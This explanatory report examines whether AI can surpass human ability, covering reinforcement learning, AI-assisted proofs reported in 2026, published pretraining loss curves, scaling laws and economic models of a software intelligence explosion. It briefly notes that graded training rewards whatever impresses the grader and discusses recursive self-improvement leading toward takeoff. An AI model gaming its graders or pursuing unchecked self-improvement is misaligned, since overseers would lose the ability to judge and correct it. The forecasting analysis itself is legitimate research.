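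A model that did all three things well would know more than anyone alive, make fewer slips, and notice connections between fields that specialists miss. These abilities would exceed any individual's, but they would all come from what people already know or can do. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model learns to do something that none of its sources could.

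### Learning from a score

A model can discover skills through reinforcement learning, because a program can reward a correct solution even if no person has written anything like it. But this works only if some of the model's attempts succeed.

If a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts should contain about ten successes to learn from. Once it solves that kind of problem reliably, it may occasionally solve slightly harder ones and can learn from those successes too. But if the chance of success is one in a billion, the same 10,000 attempts will almost certainly contain no successes to learn from. Pretraining on human text gives the model enough knowledge to succeed sometimes, and reinforcement learning then makes success more frequent.

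Chess shows how far a system can get by learning from a score. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate human players stopped at a rating of about 1500. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned from the results of games against itself, far surpassed the version of the chess engine Stockfish available at the time. AlphaZero needed no human games, but it also knew the rules and searched ahead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

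The method works less well when feedback is slow. A company may take ten years to succeed or fail, and luck affects the result, so one outcome is weak evidence of which of thousands of decisions were good. Feedback can also be expensive, as in drug trials. Developers can use simulations instead, but then the model learns what works in the simulation, which may not work in reality.

When people disagree about what a good answer is, as they might with essays or business advice, developers can have people or another model grade the answers, but training then rewards whatever impresses the grader. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argued that the intelligence of the feedback limits how far such a system can improve. That is probably too strict, because people can often recognise a better answer than any they could have written. But as a model improves, its graders may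 eventually be unable to tell which of two answers is better.

### More time and more copies

A model can also get beyond its first answer by writing out its reasoning, or by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone still has to find a successful attempt among the 300. A proof checker can do this easily. Without a checker, a developer might take the most common answer, but a correct answer that appears in only 1% of attempts usually won't be the most common.

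Voting also helps less among copies of one model than among different people, because the copies tend to share misconceptions. But copies can also cooperate by dividing up a large problem, criticising one another's work, and passing on partial results. A research group does the same, but developers can run a thousand copies of a good model far more easily than a university can hire a thousand good mathematicians.

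### The ceiling in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had made progress on a problem about prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explained that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. Three months later, Claude and a human mathematician had proved the hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero. It sharply limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

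The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code compiled, and that it proved exactly that statement. Several separate checking programs then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which they used so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Few scores are this reliable, and even here a careless check could reward a proof of a subtly different statement.

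Alpöge contributed a lot to the proof. He started in a simpler area of mathematics, then directed the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's months of guidance.

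Other results needed much less help. In October, OpenAI released hundreds at once. Williams counts 706 significant ones. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* counts 377, most of them from a single prompt. OpenAI had already settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) lists further results from GPT-6 Astra in fields including group theory and lattice cryptography.

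Forecasters had not expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved so soon. According to Williams, a group of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

These proofs show that today's models aren't limited to human-level mathematics, but they don't show that text prediction alone could have produced the proofs. The leading models also receive reinforcement learning and reason at length, and an expert guided the Riemann proof. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give the same problems to a model with the same pretraining but no reinforcement learning. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting. A reader of *GPTs are Predictors,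 not Imitators* remarked in 2024 that the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text had become an academic question, since developers were already adding other kinds of training.

It is harder to say whether the models have discovered new skills or combined old ones on an enormous scale. In May, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited by Torres, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Probably nobody has mastered all of that, so even a proof that only combined known techniques would go beyond what any one person could do. The Lean and Mathlib communities think the proof contains new ideas, but mathematicians still have to work out what they are.

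That points to one weakness, which is explaining proofs to people. Torres notes that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take nearly three years. In July, Claude Fable 5 helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about when certain algebraic operations can be undone. One mathematician made a similar complaint then, telling Fortune (2026) that people could check the result but that it would be nice to have a story to tell about it. Poor explanations may partly result from how developers train the models, because a proof checker gives an unreadable proof the same score as an elegant one. But the Riemann proof was only days old when people started complaining about its length, so this is weak evidence that AI can't explain it.

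Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, in which case the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. He has no test results to support this. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Both could be right, since tasks like planning a wedding have no definite test.

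### What language models may still lack

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) predicted that language models would never reach superintelligence, even with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. He thinks people have a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that these models lack. The human brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. In his view, language models make up for the missing core with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

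Byrnes's example of what language models couldn't do was to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human intervention. He expected a different type of AI to do such things eventually, and to arrive suddenly. He answered the objection that somebody would already have found this better method by arguing that important ideas can stay hidden for a long time. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite the $1 million prize.

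The proof that arrived the following year doesn't refute him, because proving theorems is very different from running a company, and Alpöge was there to keep the project on track. But it weakens another of his replies. He doubted that language models would discover the missing method themselves, and expected them only to help with research. A model that makes a crucial suggestion in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might well make one in the theory of learning.

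Byrnes has since said more precisely what he thinks language models lack. When a person studies a new subject for months, her brain changes as she learns, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it has to work from the text in front of it. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its prompt. He predicts that the model could not develop the subject further, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. The network would have to work through this whole chain within its fixed number of layers every time it produced a token.

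The main reply is that the model can write notes. It could work out one concept, explain it in terms it handles well, and use the explanation to reach the next. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations that turn out useful. The network also stores results from earlier tokens, which might serve part of the purpose that changes in the brain serve for a person.

Byrnes answers that the notes are like extra textbook pages, which the model still has to understand from scratch. The stored results don't fully solve the problem either, because each layer can use only what the layers below it worked out for earlier tokens. To get a conclusion from the last layer back to the first, the model has to put it into words. His critics accept this but think words may be enough, especially if training makes the model good at choosing them.

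Developers could also train a model on its own notes from time to time, which would change its parameters. Byrnes doesn't rule out that this could work, but he argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning just by imitating people who have it. Others reply that AI research may not require inventing anything as new as linear algebra was, because the training data already contain the field's main concepts.

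Byrnes said that nobody had run his linear algebra experiment. The work on the Riemann hypothesis is a partial substitute, since it produced a vast number of intermediate results that were in no training corpus. But Alpöge also worked on it for months, and he was learning the whole time.

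## What pretraining loss shows about scaling

Until late 2026, people arguing about the limits of text training had little direct evidence of how well the best models predicted text. Companies rarely published their pretraining losses because competitors could learn a lot from them. OpenAI published its record of these losses on November 22, and Anthropic followed on December 4. The figures are evidence about whether pretraining has levelled off and how much of AI's recent progress came from it.

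### The scaling law

Training a leading model costs too much for trial and error. Developers train a series of small models instead, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to the size they have in mind. *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, describes teams betting a year of a computing cluster's time on such a curve. It starts the history of these curves with a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues. A common form is

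*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Researchers estimate the other quantities from the small runs. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the beginning of a sentence doesn't determine how it ends. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

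Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model that gave the 2022 scaling law its name, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. kube-dojo's *The Scaling Laws* notes that Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, on the same computing budget.

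To see what a lower loss costs, suppose that the floor is 1.7, that both exponents are 0.3, and that a model starts with a loss of 2.1. These are round numbers in the region of published estimates. If the developer increases parameters and text by the same factor *s*, the distance above the floor shrinks by a factor of *s*^0.3, while the computing required grows by *s*². Each further fall of 0.1 then costs more than the one before:

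| Loss | Distance above floor | Computing, relative to the first row | Increase on the row before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.4 | 1 | |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 6.8 times |
| 1.9 | 0.2 | 102 | 15 times |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 10,300 | 102 times |

Even if the company used ten times as much computing power each year as the year before, its progress would appear to slow down. The loss would fall by 0.12 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

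All this assumes that the company keeps training in the same way. A better network design or cleaner training text changes the constants, so a company can also lower its loss without using more computing.

### Why loss doesn't predict particular abilities

The scaling law predicts the average loss over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any one ability. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each of which comes down to one token. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. Raising that accuracy to 99% turns a useless model into a useful one that completes the proof in 37% of attempts. The loss on those tokens falls from 0.105 to 0.010, but if they make up one in every thousand tokens of the test text, the overall loss falls by less than 0.0001, which is too little to notice on the curve.

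Researchers can also fit curves to test scores, but only for abilities that already have a test, and only once some models score above zero.

People have matched losses to abilities after the fact. OpenAI found that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't specify what they will be.

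### How much text there is

If a developer can't get more text, *B*/*D*ᵇ stops shrinking, however large the network becomes. Suppose half of the starting distance of 0.4 in the example comes from the size of the network and half from the amount of text. With the text fixed, even an infinitely large network couldn't get below a loss of 1.9.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure allows for throwing out poor text and training on good text more than once. If trends continued, Epoch expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

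How soon that happens depends heavily on how they use it. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a run that used all 300 trillion tokens would train a network of 15 trillion parameters and take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock.

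But developers often train a smaller network on much more text than Chinchilla's ratio suggests, because a smaller network is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. At that ratio, a training run would use up 300 trillion tokens at only about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. So the limit could be close or a long way off, depending on the ratio, and a company that gets near it can put it off by making its network bigger.

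Developers also train on computer code, images, transcribed speech, and text that they license from publishers or pay experts to write. Transcribing online video helps less than one might expect, because so much of it is music, game footage or near silence. Models can also write training text, as in the schemes that Cotton-Barratt and Dearnaley described. Kaplan counts this "synthetic data" among the main uses of Anthropic's computing power, along with experiments and reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures.

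### OpenAI's record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a very good predictor of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. He published OpenAI's pretraining losses partly to support his proposal that AI companies agree on limits based on loss.

The record covers 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI tested them all on the same set of its internal code, which it had kept out of their training data. It reports the results as log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. The last column below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

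| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason at length. GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, was the exception.

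Outsiders had suspected this. In early 2025, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more capable AI would come from bigger pretraining runs. He was right that companies were turning to other methods, but the wall turned out to be temporary, at least at OpenAI.

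Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the break between them in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or seven times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Other reasonable fits give a speed-up of four to ten times.

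That is the opposite of what the scaling law predicts when computing grows steadily. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record as confirmation that pretraining remained important while reinforcement learning got the attention. He still wants to see the same losses plotted against the computing used to train each model. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

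### What loss leaves out

A base model's loss is fixed before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect anything the model gains afterwards. OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show how large those gains can be. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

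| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and they scored far above GPT-4o even though their base models were practically no better at predicting text. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction and scored 10 points above GPT-4o, but 12 points below o3. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes from this that loss usually indicates the minimum a model can do. A good predictor will be at least fairly capable, but the right later training may make even a mediocre one very capable.

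Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate that a little over half of the progress in the best downloadable models (margin of error 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction by the base model. The estimate uses independent measurements of 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well each one's base model predicted text written after its training data ended, then estimated how capability depends on that loss and on the release date. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall.

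Ivanov couldn't test the leading companies' models and isn't sure that this holds for them. It clearly didn't hold for OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3, when nearly all the progress came from other sources.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses come from different text and use different units, so a Claude model's 0.25 can't be set against a GPT model's 0.76. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. 凤凰网 gives these figures:

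| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
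| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Here too capability can rise while loss doesn't change, as happened between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the acceleration is milder. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.025 a year from then until Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model it fell by another 0.025 in seven months, or 0.043 a year. That last rate is probably too high, because the seven months start at Mythos Preview's release, when Anthropic had already had the model for some time, and end before the newer model's release.

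METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. Part of the contrast comes from the previous two years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's hardly moved, which makes OpenAI's later speedup look sharper.

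### Why OpenAI's loss started falling faster

The bend could partly be an artefact of the measurement. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the company may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 90. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits it into 95 longer tokens, equally good prediction gives a loss of about 0.95. The switch could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It couldn't have caused a steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

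OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Since every model was scored on the same test, an unrepresentative sample would distort all the scores similarly, so this alone seems unlikely to produce a bend. The kind of text may matter more. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the shape of the graph, and points out that recent models train more heavily on code, which is also what the test contains. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because models that predicted code well also tended to predict web text well, and his main estimate hardly changed when he switched between the two. Still, his models weren't OpenAI's, and an internal codebase is an odd sample of human writing. If earlier GPT models wrote some of it, it might be unusually easy for later ones to predict.

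Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact. Anthropic's curve somewhat supports him, since it was measured on different text and also steepened in 2026.

If the bend is mostly real, the most mundane explanation is a backlog of improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, connects this with the widely held belief that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, the company fixed what was wrong, applied all the improvements its researchers had accumulated, then trained several larger models in quick succession on computing power it already had. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for this between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw doesn't claim to know that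 this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another is better.

The long-run average is consistent with a backlog. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, less than twice METR's figure for the slow period.

Scaling must have contributed something, as GPT-4.5 had already shown that a larger model could lower the loss. It is hard to say how much, because the estimate depends on the scaling law's floor, and the losses alone aren't enough to determine OpenAI's. With the exponents from the earlier example, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 18 times as much computing if the floor were 0.5, but about 3,100 times as much if it were 0.7. It is easy to believe that a company that had been stuck for two years made an 18-fold increase, but not a 3,100-fold one.

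The explanation with the most serious implications is that AI systems were by then speeding up the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities there advancing at roughly twice the earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI's help. OpenAI's researchers have similar tools, but a doubling is much smaller than the four- to tenfold change in OpenAI's loss. The timing also fits poorly, because most of the work behind a model from early 2026 took place in 2024 and 2025, when AI was much less help. I would also expect help that improves gradually to bend the curve gradually. AI assistance is a more plausible explanation for the later part of the fall, from Spud onwards.

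So a backlog and renewed scaling probably explain most of the initial break, and AI's contribution is uncertain. The next year should help settle how much AI contributed, because a backlog runs out. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI will enter the range of 0.68 to 0.70 around February 2027 and reach the bottom a month or two later. If the pace drops back to the long average of 0.04 a year, OpenAI will enter the range in late summer 2027 and reach the bottom in early 2028.

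### Why other measures show no break

If base models suddenly began improving several times faster, scores on ordinary tests should also rise faster. The Epoch index and METR's own capability index show no such acceleration in early 2026.

On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason in a research note, Techkoll reports. METR gave the note less review than its usual work. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from producing more tokens, as when they reason at length. The capability indexes reward both because they let models write as much as they like, while loss measures only prediction.

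OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 got much better at using long outputs while their base models stayed about the same. In 2026 the base models improved quickly. If gains from long outputs slowed at about the same time, overall capability could have kept rising at a steady rate.

The same mismatch appeared earlier, in reverse. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, shortly before reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time.

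nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments that the writer has kept adding to since, breaks the index down by company. The 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that both times the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic took up later. If so, people who credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI-assisted research may be giving a new explanation to something that had already happened at OpenAI without it.

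The METR note is still only a hypothesis. One test would be to score old and new models under the same strict limit on output length. If the hypothesis is right, the 2026 models should lead their predecessors by more with the limit than without it.

### Whether scaling on text is enough

Pretraining losses don't support the simplest version of the generality claim, that developers only need to keep making networks larger and training them on more human writing. OpenAI's models went from answering questions to working through long problems using base models barely better than GPT-4. Most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 therefore didn't show up in the loss.

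The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, in which text training supplies the knowledge and later training makes it usable. GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o suggests that better prediction is useful by itself, and nearly half of the progress in Ivanov's downloadable models was associated with better prediction. Neither company's curve shows any sign that prediction stops improving around human level. OpenAI's loss was falling fastest just as its models began to settle famous problems in mathematics. But these curves can't show how much of the improvement came from human writing, since developers also train on text that models wrote.

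Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that the size of a training run is now a poor guide to what the model can do. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run, although it would still need enormous computing power for experiments and for generating data. If progress depended mainly on bigger runs, the supply of chips and electricity would limit its speed, which would favour the gradual path. But if it depends more on finding better methods, AI can do the research needed to find them.

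## When AI research that speeds itself up becomes an explosion

AI that does AI research won't necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. Every improvement gives a company better AI researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress accelerates only if the researchers improve faster than new ideas get harder to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a toy model. A company's computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress is slowing down. If each doubling instead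 takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and any number of them fit within eight months. Progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down when it takes more.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed a general equation for technological progress in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much useful research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing, and let *E* be research effort. Then

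growth rate of *A* = θ · *E*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and θ is a constant.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to efficiency, so *E* = *cA*. Substituting this gives

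growth rate of *A* = θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, exceed 1. *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that factor is 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, it is 1.15, and each doubling takes about 15% longer. If the first doubling takes three months, the two cases soon separate:

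| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 2.6 months | 3.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 10.5 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 17 months | 5 years |
| Total time for twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 22 months | 25 years |

In the faster case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 23 months. Software can't improve without limit, so the equation must stop applying before then.

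Progress can still be very fast for a while when *r* is below 1. Forethought gives an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold within the first year. That may be similar to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from all sources, including hardware, but the improvement would start from AI that can already do all of AI research.

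The starting speed therefore matters as much as *r*. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagined AI that replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guessed that software would then improve about 8 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 2 to 32 times. The gradual path requires this first jump to be modest and *r* to be low.

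The substitution *E* = *cA* also requires AI to do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the stage before that, when only people can do some of the tasks. Better efficiency gives a company more AI labour for the tasks it has already automated, while better capability shrinks the share that people have to do. Suppose research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and people work only on the 10% that AI can't do. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, however many AI systems the company runs. Cutting the human share to 1% would raise that limit to 100 times.

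### Estimating the returns to research

Nobody can yet observe *r* for research that AI does entirely by itself, so the estimates come from human research. If effort grows steadily, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, because its developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI converted each improvement in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so *r* could still be slightly above 1.

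For four other kinds of software, Epoch had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing on the subject. Its central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. None was significantly above 1. The equation uses the cost of running a system, but the vision estimate is based on the cost of training one, and the reinforcement learning estimate on how much data it needs. For the whole US economy, estimates are only about 0.25 to 0.32.

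Davidson and Houlden started from the computer vision figure and adjusted it for a company whose AI does all the research on fixed hardware:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
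| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate is above 1 only because of the first adjustment. Small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 for this adjustment, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5, so they used 2. Without that factor, the central estimate would be about 0.6.

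The choice of data matters just as much in direct studies of language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) first measured research effort by the number of papers on language processing. This put *r* above 1, even at the low end of their 90% range. They then measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, computing power grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew by 1.1 a year, and dividing that by the growth in effort gives an *r* of about 0.96.

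Both measures leave out ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, language models use "residual connections", a design feature that comes largely from computer vision research. Also counting academic research would probably lower the growth rate of effort, and so raise *r*, but there is no good record of how much computing academics used.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked instead whether the feedback is strong enough now. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated from the speed-ups AI engineers report that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research productivity would have to quadruple to meet the threshold,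 but at 9% per point it would increase only 2.4-fold.

So by September 2026 the feedback was probably still too weak, though it was getting stronger. Progress can speed up anyway if companies keep adding staff and computing power, so a period of faster progress, like the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, doesn't prove that the feedback is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that models might become much better at optimising AI software without becoming much better at most of the work that people pay for.

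### Why researchers need computers

The equation so far leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a company that can run a million automated researchers may not have enough computers to run a million experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing. Under a standard economic assumption, research effort is then proportional to computing^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). If computing is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26%. The exponent of 1/3 on labour divides *r* by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden adjusted for the same problem but cut their estimate only from 4 to 3. Dividing by three at that step would have lowered their final figure to about 0.5.

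Even this may overstate the chance of an explosion, because the formula lets extra researchers keep speeding things up without limit. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, more labour always helps, though by less and less. Below 1, adding labour alone can speed up research only to a certain point.

Suppose labour *L* and computing *K* have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. Research output is then

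*Y* = 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*)

With one unit of each, output is 1. Ten units of labour raise it to 20/11, or about 1.8, and a thousand raise it to almost 2. Unlimited labour can therefore at most double output while computing stays fixed. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity:

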